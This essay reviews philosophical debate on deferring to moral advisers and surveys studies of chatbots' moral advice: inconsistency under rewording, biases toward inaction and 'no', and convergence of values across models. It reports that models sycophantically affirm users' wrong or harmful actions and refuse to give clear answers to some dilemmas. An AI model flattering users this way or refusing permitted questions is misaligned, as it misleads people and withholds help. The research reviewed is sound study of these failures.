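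Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. He supposed that moral questions have true answers and that people could know the app was reliable. Even so, he thought there would be something wrong with simply following its answers, unlike relying on Google Maps for directions. The example sets aside the faults of real chatbots, so any problem with deferring to Google Morals would also apply to a much better ChatGPT.

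### What deference could cost even when the advice is right

Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that people who defer miss out on moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why she should keep a promise can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to do in a similar case. If she promised to sell her uncle a laptop and has only been told to keep her promise, she may not know what to do if she learns that he lied about why he needed it. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practising rather than by being told.

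Hills also thinks an action earns full moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is responding to the advice rather than to whatever makes cheating a customer wrong.

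Howell doubts that deferring keeps people from acting for the right reasons. A woman who learns from her priest that lying is wrong can tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. In the same way, a driver who hears on the radio that a bridge has collapsed avoids it because it has collapsed. Howell seems right about the woman's motive, but Hills can reply that the fact that lying is wrong doesn't explain why it is wrong, and the woman still doesn't know why.

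Howell's second objection compares two invented characters. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic principles from Google Morals and reasons expertly from there. Ursula reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but can't explain her reasons well. Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks, even though Urkel would be the better moral agent if understanding were all that mattered.

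Howell concludes that deference is mainly a problem of character. His example is Gary the Googler, who distrusts his own moral judgment and looks up every moral question in an app. Gary's desire to do right is a virtue, and he does act rightly. But when the app tells him to give money away, his gift doesn't come from generosity. He may not care about the people he helps, just as someone can accept that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and have no wish to hear it. Howell finds fault with Gary rather than with his actions, and allows that people in Gary's position should often defer.

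Hills replies that the same gap can arise without advice, since a person can see that she ought to help the needy yet not care very much. Accepting good advice might also be a first step towards having the right feelings and a fuller set of beliefs. This is convincing for a single piece of advice, but less so for Gary, who never develops either.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks that how people get a moral belief matters less than how they keep it. Suppose a student accepts a professor's moral conclusion without following the argument. If she later thinks it through and sees why it is right, there is little wrong with her having deferred. If she still believes it 20 years later only because the professor said so, something has gone wrong. It would be fine for her to rely on the professor that long about a non-moral question, such as the mating habits of arctic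 foxes.

Some philosophers also object that moral views taken from others are inauthentic, or that people who defer give up their autonomy. Howell doubts the objection about autonomy, because Gary freely chooses to consult the app and can still ignore its answer.

These critics can accept that deferring is sometimes justified. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp says their view is best understood as the claim that relying on moral testimony is bad in one respect, which other considerations can outweigh. Understood this way, the view survives many apparent counterexamples. For example, if someone has to defer in an emergency, deferring is still bad in that respect, but something else matters more.

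### When deferring is the responsible choice

In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2012) thinks strange examples have misled critics of moral deference. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his expensive suit. The call is bizarre, but Sliwa argues that the problem is that he didn't already know the answer, and that phoning a reliable friend was then the best thing he could do.

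Her own examples are more ordinary. In one, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's family has offered less than half the cost. They wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to give more. Even if they know exactly how his parents would react, they may not know whether asking would be fair, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust.

Sliwa gives two reasons why this is sensible. Tom and Sara will have to pay any shortfall or cut their plans, so their own interests could bias them. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, which Sliwa compares to reading an X-ray. People get better at it with practice, and some have had more than others. Someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness that an only child would miss.

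In earlier work that Sliwa quotes, Hills distinguished taking moral advice from trusting moral testimony. Hills has no objection to taking advice, which means examining it critically and using it to guide one's own thinking. Sliwa answers that a biased person should sometimes avoid thinking further. If the laptop seller wants the extra $100 and keeps deliberating after her aunt tells her to keep the promise, she may only be giving herself time to find an excuse.

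The two sides disagree less on this question than they seem to. Hills reports wide agreement that people may defer when they have good reason to think their own judgment is too biased or flawed. Hills discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting all but the most blatant examples. Jones thinks he should have believed the women he knew when they called certain men sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

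David Enoch goes further, arguing in *Moral Deference* that deferring to a moral expert can be a duty, because people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly when other things are equal. He imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and is ashamed of it a few weeks later. His colleague Alon sees what is wrong with each war from the first day. When another war breaks out, it seems justified to the man, and he has the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch thinks he should vote as Alon advises, because trusting his own judgment would put other people's lives at unnecessary risk.

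A critic can reply that this man is still trusting himself, because he is adopting the opinion he expects to hold in a few weeks, which Alon tends to reach sooner. His evidence that Alon is reliable is that he has always come to agree with Alon after thinking for himself. Gary can't collect evidence like that, because he never thinks any question through.

Enoch accepts that deference still seems "fishy" and attributes this to the emotions connected with moral judgment. We expect a good person to be moved by the people dying in the war, not by the abstract fact that something wrong is happening. Someone who has only Alon's verdict knows that the war is wrong without seeing what makes it wrong. This is close to Howell's complaint about Gary, though Enoch doesn't think it is a reason to vote for the war.

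### How can people tell whether a moral adviser is reliable?

Enoch's argument depends on people knowing whom to trust. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but the laptop seller has no similar way to check whether her aunt was right about promises. McGrath (2023) points out that people usually have to make moral judgments of their own to decide how reliable someone else is on moral questions. She accepts that deference can provide moral knowledge, but thinks it falls short of the ideal of doing the right thing for the right reasons.

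Sliwa replies that people have no independent check on their own moral judgment either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer their own judgment to a friend's. They also trust other people's arithmetic, although they can check it only by doing arithmetic. An adviser needn't be an expert on morality in general if people have reason to think her reliable on the question at hand, perhaps because she has nothing to gain or has answered similar questions sensibly. Howell adds that people can test an adviser on questions they judge well themselves, then rely on her for others.

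These replies show that people can have evidence about an adviser's moral reliability, but the evidence is weakest on the questions where they most want help. Sliwa herself thinks that people shouldn't settle controversial questions by taking someone's word. A person who becomes a vegetarian because one thoughtful friend says eating meat is wrong could easily have asked an equally thoughtful friend who disagrees. That person would be like the owner of a supposed Monet who picks one side when distinguished experts disagree about whether it is a fake.

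### How much should one recommendation change someone's mind?

If people knew how reliable an adviser was, they could calculate how much weight to give the advice. Suppose the seller is 60% confident that she should keep her promise. An adviser who is right 70% of the time on questions like this tells her to sell to the stranger.

In 100 such situations, keeping the promise would be right in 60, and the adviser would wrongly recommend selling in 18 of those (30%). Selling would be right in the other 40, and the adviser would recommend it in 28 of those (70%). The adviser would therefore recommend selling 46 times and be right 28 times, so the seller's confidence that she should sell ought to rise from 40% to 28/46, or about 61%.

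So a recommendation without reasons can be enough to change which option she thinks is right. But the result depends on the adviser's accuracy and her starting confidence. If the adviser were right 60% of the time, her confidence that selling is right should end up at exactly 50%. If the adviser were right 55% of the time, it should reach only 45%, and she should still favour keeping the promise. If she had started out 90% sure about keeping it, the adviser who is right 70% of the time should raise her confidence in selling only from 10% to 21%.

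The calculation assumes that exactly one of the two options is right, that her initial 60% was reasonable, and that the adviser is equally accurate whichever option is right. Suppose instead that the adviser recommends selling 90% of the time when selling is right, but also half the time when keeping the promise is right. Its average accuracy across the two cases is still 70%, but its advice to sell should now leave her only about 55% confident in selling.

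The recommendation must also be independent of her own view. If she described her uncle to a chatbot as rich and ungrateful, its advice to sell may partly reflect her wish for the money, in which case she would be counting that wish as new evidence.

The adviser's 70% is the hardest number to find. If the seller scores a chatbot by comparing its answers to ten old dilemmas with her own, a chatbot that copies her answers will score ten out of ten, even if she got four wrong. Testing it only on questions with obvious answers would avoid this problem but show little about how it does on hard ones.

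Her decision should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Even if she is correct to be 61% confident that selling is right, she may reasonably keep her promise if breaking it wrongly would be much worse than losing $100 unnecessarily.

### The case for AI moral advisers

Savulescu and Maslen, and later Giubilini and Savulescu, proposed AI moral advisers as a remedy for human weaknesses much like the ones Sliwa describes. Software has no friends or finances of its own to protect, so it might notice when self-interest or prejudice is distorting someone's judgment. According to Landes and colleagues, supporters of such advisers often argue that if a machine makes better moral decisions than a person, the person will behave better by listening to it.

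Howell is less troubled by someone who asks a priest to apply values they share than by someone who adopts a new value because the priest says so. He might therefore object less to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which would take account of its user's own principles. He is more troubled when the person doesn't know whose values lie behind the answer. People who ask a general-purpose chatbot often don't know this.

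The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that people shouldn't follow moral advice from machines at all. He thinks moral advisers need to be able to stand behind their words, and that we judge whether they are wise and compassionate partly by their faces, voices and gestures. The ethicist Nikolaj Møller replies in *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, a 2022 essay published by Media Evolution, that readers often recognise wisdom in a book, and that a paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can give wise advice.

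Møller's examples answer the point about faces and voices, and chatbots can now speak expressively anyway. But the writer and the veteran have life experience and can be held accountable for what they say, so the examples don't answer the point about standing behind one's words. Møller thinks good judgment matters more than authority, and that it is reasonable to follow an adviser who judges better than you do. He suggests looking for relevant experience and freedom from bias. In 2022, he knew of no AI with better moral judgment than an average adult.

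Other proposals try to avoid deference. Lara and Deckers, and Volkman and Gabriels, suggest an AI that discusses moral questions as Socrates did. It might ask the seller whether she would break her promise for $210, or whether she would be willing to tell her uncle the real reason, instead of telling her to keep the promise. If she reaches her own conclusion, she has practised the abilities that Hills values. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when it is cooperative and they don't simply defer to it.

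A Socratic adviser has drawbacks too. It can steer her by its choice of questions, and the longer she deliberates, the more chances she has to talk herself into taking the money. She may also just want an answer, and the experiments on bare recommendations suggest that many people will accept one.

### Does it matter that a chatbot has no commitment to the truth?

Hicks and colleagues and the philosopher Shannon Vallor raise a more basic objection to LLMs. As Landes and colleagues summarise it, LLMs produce text from statistical patterns in language, without concern for whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues call the result "bullshit", a term philosophers use for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Landes and colleagues conclude that deferring to an LLM on moral questions is particularly inappropriate.

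But they don't think people should ignore an AI's moral advice, because a good reason is good whoever offers it. The reasons don't help someone who reads only the final recommendation and follows it, though.

The objection may be weaker than it seems. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people rightly rely on it because they have evidence that it is accurate. If there were similar evidence about a chatbot's moral advice, the chatbot's indifference to the truth wouldn't make its advice worthless. But that indifference does remove an ordinary reason for trusting an adviser before such evidence is available. An honest aunt, for example, will usually admit when she isn't sure what to say, because she cares whether her niece gets it right.

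### What hidden authorship changes

If a cousin sends the seller a chatbot's reply as his own, how much that matters depends on which of these views is right. If only the reasons count, it matters very little, and on Hills's view the seller can gain the same understanding from the reasons whoever wrote them.

On Sliwa's view, who gives moral advice can matter a great deal, because people defer to particular advisers for particular reasons. In one of her examples, a white student relies on a classmate from a minority group to tell him whether a joke is racist or merely distasteful, because the classmate may have had more practice at telling the difference. If the classmate has pasted in a chatbot's answer, that reason no longer applies, even if the answer is correct.

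A reader who is wrong about who wrote the advice may use the wrong accuracy figure in the calculation, and so trust the advice too little as well as too much. Suppose the seller thinks the reply came from her cousin, who she believes is right 70% of the time, but it came from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Her confidence in selling rises to 61%, when it should rise to 73%.

Not knowing who wrote the advice matters most if Sparrow is right that an adviser must stand behind it. The cousin might stand behind the reply if he read it carefully and agreed with it before sending it. If he only copied and pasted it, the seller wrongly believes that someone has considered her problem. For Howell, knowing who wrote the reply would not solve the main problem, because a verdict the seller merely accepts does not draw on her character.

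### When is deference warranted?

Philosophers on both sides accept that some people should defer. Young children have to, and so do adults with good reason to distrust their own judgment. Knutzen adds that initial deference is called for only when the matter is urgent, since otherwise people can wait and think. He also accepts deference by people who can't work the question out, or whose time would be better spent on something else that matters morally. Sliwa requires a reason to think the adviser is reliable on the particular question, and she objects to people who ask for advice only so they can blame someone else later.

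Suppose the stranger wants an answer in ten minutes, and the seller knows that the money is tempting her. If she has good evidence that her adviser is fair about such things, even Hills and Howell could accept that she should defer, though they would still think it better if she didn't need to. Knutzen would want her to think the question through afterwards, so that she doesn't have to ask again the next time she regrets a promise.

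If she has a week to decide and no special reason to distrust herself, the views differ. Knutzen thinks there is a presumption that she should work it out for herself. He reads Enoch as committed to the view that she should defer whenever she reasonably believes deferring would make her moral beliefs more accurate. Hills would let her discuss the problem with the adviser, but thinks a virtuous person would rarely just accept the answer.

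This disagreement would remain even with better AI. If people had a chatbot they knew was as reliable as Google Morals, Sliwa's worry about controversial questions would disappear, and Enoch's argument would apply to almost everything they asked it. Howell would still think that someone who looked up every answer lacks something a good person has.

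## Is the advice reliable enough to deserve deference?

Howell assumed that Google Morals gave true answers. People who ask ChatGPT about a promise have no such guarantee, and there is no agreed list of right answers to check its advice against. Researchers can still detect unreliability by rewording a question or adding irrelevant details to see whether the advice changes. They can also compare ChatGPT's reasoning with what experts think a good answer should contain, and check whether it just tells users what they want to hear.

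Contradictions limit how accurate an adviser can be. Suppose a chatbot answers "no" when the laptop seller asks whether she should keep her promise, and "no" again when she asks whether she should break it. If one of the options is right, one of those answers is wrong. A chatbot that contradicts itself on 40 out of 100 such pairs has given at least 40 wrong answers out of 200, so it can't be right more than 80% of the time. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a chatbot that told everyone to break their promises would be consistent but often wrong.

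### Opposite answers to the same question

The first public version of ChatGPT did badly on this test. When Krügel and colleagues rephrased the question while collecting answers for their trolley experiment, ChatGPT argued for either side at random.

Later models can seem more consistent in their answers to moral questions. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, did so 99.2% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

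Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with the same version of GPT-4o and three other models, then varied the wording. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, with the two reasoning models on the right.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I pull the lever?", naming the trolley problem without describing it | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
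| The same, but asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| "Should I pull the lever?", with a full description | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With the original wording, GPT-4o said "no" only 17% of the time and refused or avoided a clear answer 69% of the time, so its low rate of "yes" was not a sign of rule-based principles. Himmelreich attributes these responses to the phrase "Should I", which may set off the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a full description kept the phrase and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time.

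"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are also different questions, since an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. The clearest inconsistency is therefore between answers to prompts that name the trolley problem and answers to prompts that describe it, because the question and the case are the same in both.

GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. They were yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although Himmelreich used the same model version and wording. OpenAI may have altered the safety filters that run alongside the model.

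The reasoning models were much more consistent on this problem, but not on the bridge dilemma. There, o3-mini approved of pushing the stranger 2% of the time with the original wording and 71% of the time with a full description. It refused to answer the original question in 86% of cases.

### A preference for doing nothing and for saying no

Other contradictions follow a pattern. Many people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing equal harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger version of this bias in LLMs. They gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models usually recommended inaction, more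 often than people did.

Some of the dilemmas were about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that benefits many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only that the person carry on as before.

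Cheung and her co-authors also found a bias towards the word "no". If someone is on an important call and their roommate has a serious problem, a model might answer "no" to both "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on it?" In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

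Both biases may come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), Dolan explains that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them and the version without this training did not. This comparison covers only one model family. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that the model would have given the opposite answer to a reworded question.

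Lee, Song and colleagues (2026, *OMIT the Action*) tested omission bias on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to kill the deer. In the second, he will kill it unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

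The eight models chose inaction in both versions of between 6% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Gemma 3 12B). In each family tested at two sizes, the larger model did this less. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but wasn't the most consistent model, because it chose to intervene in both versions of 23% of pairs. It was consistent in 71% of pairs, compared with 84% for Llama 3.1 70B. The scenarios were also unusually hard, because Lee and colleagues had selected cases on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On a random sample, the average rate of omission bias fell from about 30% to 17%.

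Answering "no" to both questions about the deer may not be a mistake. Some philosophers think doing something is morally different from allowing it, and a person might also feel that she should not overrule her friend. The ceiling on accuracy applies here only if the outcome is all that matters. The bias towards "no" is harder to defend, because leaving the call and not staying on it are the same act.

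More recent models are still sensitive to the form of a question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with different amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias caused by the question's form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent bias, a pull of 0.91 towards "no" out of a maximum of 1. Most of this pull came from the word "no" itself, and the rest came from its place in the list of options.

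GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost free of bias when Huang reversed the yes-or-no questions. But when the options were labelled A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. An ordinary test for contradictions would have missed this bias. Claude Opus 5 was among the least biased models at its maximum reasoning setting, where every bias was small, but it showed several biases when it answered without reasoning.

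These tests probably exaggerate the problem for people who ask a chatbot for advice in the usual way, since few of them demand a one-word answer. When Huang let the models state their decisions in free text and had another model classify them, the results agreed well with the models' ratings of each option on a numerical scale (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable leanings that the yes-or-no format had distorted. A seller who asks for a one-word verdict is more likely to get a distorted answer than one who lets the chatbot explain its answer.

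Even in free text, irrelevant details in a person's message can affect the advice they get. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports an experiment that added material from a set of 60 emotionally charged but morally irrelevant texts and images to moral questions. In some cases the additions shifted the models' judgments by 30% or more, and unpleasant material was especially likely to make the answers worse. People who ask for moral advice are often upset, so their messages may contain a lot of such material.

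### Advice that agrees with the user

An adviser can also be unreliable by being too agreeable. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points across three sets of messages:

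- On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where readers had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the action 47% of the time.

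Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such affirmation affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

People who had talked to the affirming chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who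 had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

Participants still preferred the adviser that affirmed them. In the live conversations and one of the imagined disputes, they rated its ability and its morals 6–9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain why they discouraged apologies.

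The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Some participants who discussed real conflicts may have been in the right, in which case becoming more confident was not a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because independent readers had judged the behaviour in them to be wrong.

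### Are people on Reddit too harsh?

Maier and colleagues object that the comparison with humans relies overwhelmingly on Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative, so a chatbot could look sycophantic merely by being as polite as an ordinary friend. Cheng and colleagues also picked disputes in which Reddit had judged against the poster. This sets the human rate of affirmation at 0% by definition, so any judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would have scored higher.

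Cheng and colleagues partly answer this by reporting similar results when paid online workers judged the disputes instead. Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their donation experiment, where human advisers and GPT-5.5 had the same task and similar instructions. GPT-5.5 affirmed what the person had in mind in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. GPT-5.5 never challenged anyone outright, and the human advisers rarely did (3%).

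The donation experiment shows that a chatbot agrees with people more than other people do, so the gap doesn't depend on the norms of Reddit. But it doesn't show that the chatbot was wrong to agree. Keeping most of a lottery prize isn't wrong, and an adviser who approves of giving £20 to charity may be right. The evidence that chatbots agree when they shouldn't comes from the Reddit disputes and the forged signatures.

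### What agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence only if the adviser agrees more often with people who are right than with people who are wrong. The ratio of those two rates, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far advice should change someone's mind under the updating rule described earlier. For an adviser who is right 70% of the time on either kind of question, the ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3.

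An adviser who affirms everyone is as likely to agree with someone who is wrong as with someone who is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement is not evidence. If the seller is 60% confident that she should keep her promise and this adviser agrees, she should still be 60% confident. Agreement that sounds thoughtful should not change her confidence either, because she would have received equally thoughtful agreement if she had been wrong.

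Real chatbots do slightly better. Suppose one agrees with 51% of people who are in the wrong (the average rate on the Reddit disputes) and 90% of people who are in the right (an invented figure). Among 100 people in the seller's position, 60 are right, and the chatbot agrees with 54 of them. It also agrees with about 20 of the 40 who are wrong. Its agreement should therefore raise the seller's confidence that she is right from 60% to about 73%.

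Disagreement from the same chatbot would be much stronger evidence than agreement. It would disagree with only 6 of the 60 people who are right but with about 20 of the 40 who are wrong, so her confidence should fall to about 23%. People may instead give more weight to agreement, since Cheng's participants put more trust in the chatbot that agreed with them.

Researchers can look for this problem without deciding who is right. ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy that Cheng and others published in 2025, includes 1,591 disputes that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes. Each appears once as the original poster told it and once from the other party's side. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is responding to whoever is speaking. The seller could try the same thing by describing the laptop sale as her uncle would see it. (Two people in a dispute can both have behaved reasonably,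 so the occasional double affirmation is no proof of sycophancy.)

### Are current models less sycophantic?

AI advice is reliable enough by the standard of older sycophancy tests, which checked whether a model would abandon a correct answer when the user objected, or accept a false premise in the question. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports such tests on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. The rate of sycophancy was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. The samples were small, but the drop is large enough to suggest that developers have mostly dealt with these simple forms of sycophancy.

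The subtler kind of sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user without accepting a false claim, has lasted longer. The same work applied ELEPHANT to Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that the model accepted the poster's one-sided account in 5 of 10 disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster. With a prompt that made it reason differently, the model accepted the poster's account in none of them.

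*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is a broader survey, covering 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and others behind the leading chat products in September 2026. The researchers had another model count the considerations for and against the user's position in each reply. Every model gave more support than opposition on average. Some of that support may have been deserved, because people often have good reasons for what they plan to do. But newer models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than older ones, so there is no sign that developers have solved the problem.

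Anthropic's own tests are more encouraging. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes the company's automated audit, which scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, 1.77. The audit and the survey of 102 models can both be right, because a chatbot can avoid gushing and still offer four reasons for the user's plan and one against.

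Most of these tests send questions through a developer interface (API) instead of the app or website people normally use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that the two can give different results. A company may add hidden instructions to its app, so the laptop seller may encounter a different rate from the one measured through the API.

### What experts think of the reasoning

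Consistency and independence are weak evidence that advice is good. To assess quality more directly, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 23,018 criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion names something that good reasoning should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. Good reasoning for either decision can score well, so the test doesn't depend on agreement about which decision is right.

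Fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice. They satisfied only 53% of those about identifying considerations and 48% of those about weighing them against each other. These scores were for the models' reasoning before they answered, or a summary of it, not for the replies users would read.

Models' scores on this test barely correlated with their popularity in blind user comparisons. With so few models, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to treat people's high ratings of AI moral advice as evidence that its reasoning is good.

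Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores are due more to the test than to the models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written ordinary analyses, which never mention everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88% and 89% of the philosophers' criteria. The philosophers had also made 44% of their criteria narrower than their instructions allowed. After Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

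They argue convincingly that a score of 50% or 70% does not by itself mean poor reasoning. In a check by Chiu and colleagues, analyses that experts wrote to be high quality averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. But the rewritten test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either a very small model reasons about morality nearly as well as a leading one, or the test no longer distinguishes good reasoning from a competent list of relevant points.

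Zhu and Lazar accept that the test can't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. A current chatbot will probably mention most of what bears on the laptop sale, including points the seller had missed, and she can judge those for herself. If she defers to the recommendation without weighing the reasons, she is relying on the part of the reply that the experts' criteria test least, and her own account of her uncle may have influenced that recommendation.

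## Could shared AI advisers make moral views more alike?

A chatbot that gives bad advice about promises can mislead far more people than an aunt with the same blind spot, because many more people ask it for advice. Even if its advice is good, widespread reliance on the same chatbot may reduce the variety of moral views or moral reasons across a population, which researchers call homogenization. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of how LLMs weigh values in everyday dilemmas, describes the worry that models may reinforce dominant norms and marginalize other value systems.

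Shared AI advisers would make moral views more alike only if they gave different people similar moral advice and those people moved towards it. There is a lot of evidence that models resemble one another morally, though some studies have found otherwise, and experiments have shown that AI advice can change people's judgments. No study has shown that AI advice has made moral views more alike in a real population.

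### Do different models give similar moral advice?

Models agree most about broad values. *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (2025) questioned six leading LLMs directly and analysed their answers to well-known dilemmas. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All six models put care and fairness first and gave less weight to the other three. In *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, Dolan (2025) describes a study which found that even Grok, whose maker presents it as an alternative to "woke" AI, answers controversial questions much as its competitors do.

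The reasons models give are also less varied than people's. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, with an average of 32 readers' judgments on each. They collected the same number of judgments from ten LLMs in six families and identified the values mentioned in each explanation. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists, but the models relied on them much more heavily, especially autonomy (22.3% of mentions, against 5.5% for people).

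Part of this gap may exist because the Reddit readers replied to the original posts, while the models saw retellings by GPT-4o-mini. The retellings could have left out details that prompted some of the readers' reasons.

The models' verdicts matched people's well when people agreed with one another, but poorly when they disagreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the readers' share by about 34 percentage points. The models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable". If readers split 50–50 over a dilemma, a 34-point gap could mean that 84 out of 100 people who asked the model would be told their behaviour was acceptable. Drawing the answers from a mixture of models reduced the gap only to about 30 points, so people who use different chatbots may still get the same verdict.

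Other studies find more disagreement between models. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which models rarely agreed about everyday dilemmas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models differ from one another in the moral foundations they rely on, and that these differences grow as models become more capable.

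These findings are partly compatible, because advisers with the same broad values can disagree about a particular case. One chatbot might tell the laptop seller to keep her promise because she cares about her uncle, while another tells her to sell to the stranger because $300 is a fair price. Such advice could make people's reasons more alike while leaving their decisions as varied as before. Inconsistency within a single model can also keep decisions varied, since two sellers who word the same question differently may get opposite verdicts.

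### The same model in different languages

A chatbot used around the world could preserve moral variety if the moral views it gave in each language matched those of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They asked it questions from two large international surveys, which ask people to rate on a ten-point scale whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or the death penalty can be justified. The model answered in the languages the surveys had used in each country.

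Its answers did vary by language, but the variation didn't reproduce the differences between populations. Western and non-Western countries were generally closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. The size of the effect depended on the topic:

- On cheating, fare-dodging and bribery, the model condemned the behaviour almost everywhere, more strongly than people did.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its answers clustered around values typical of rich Western countries.
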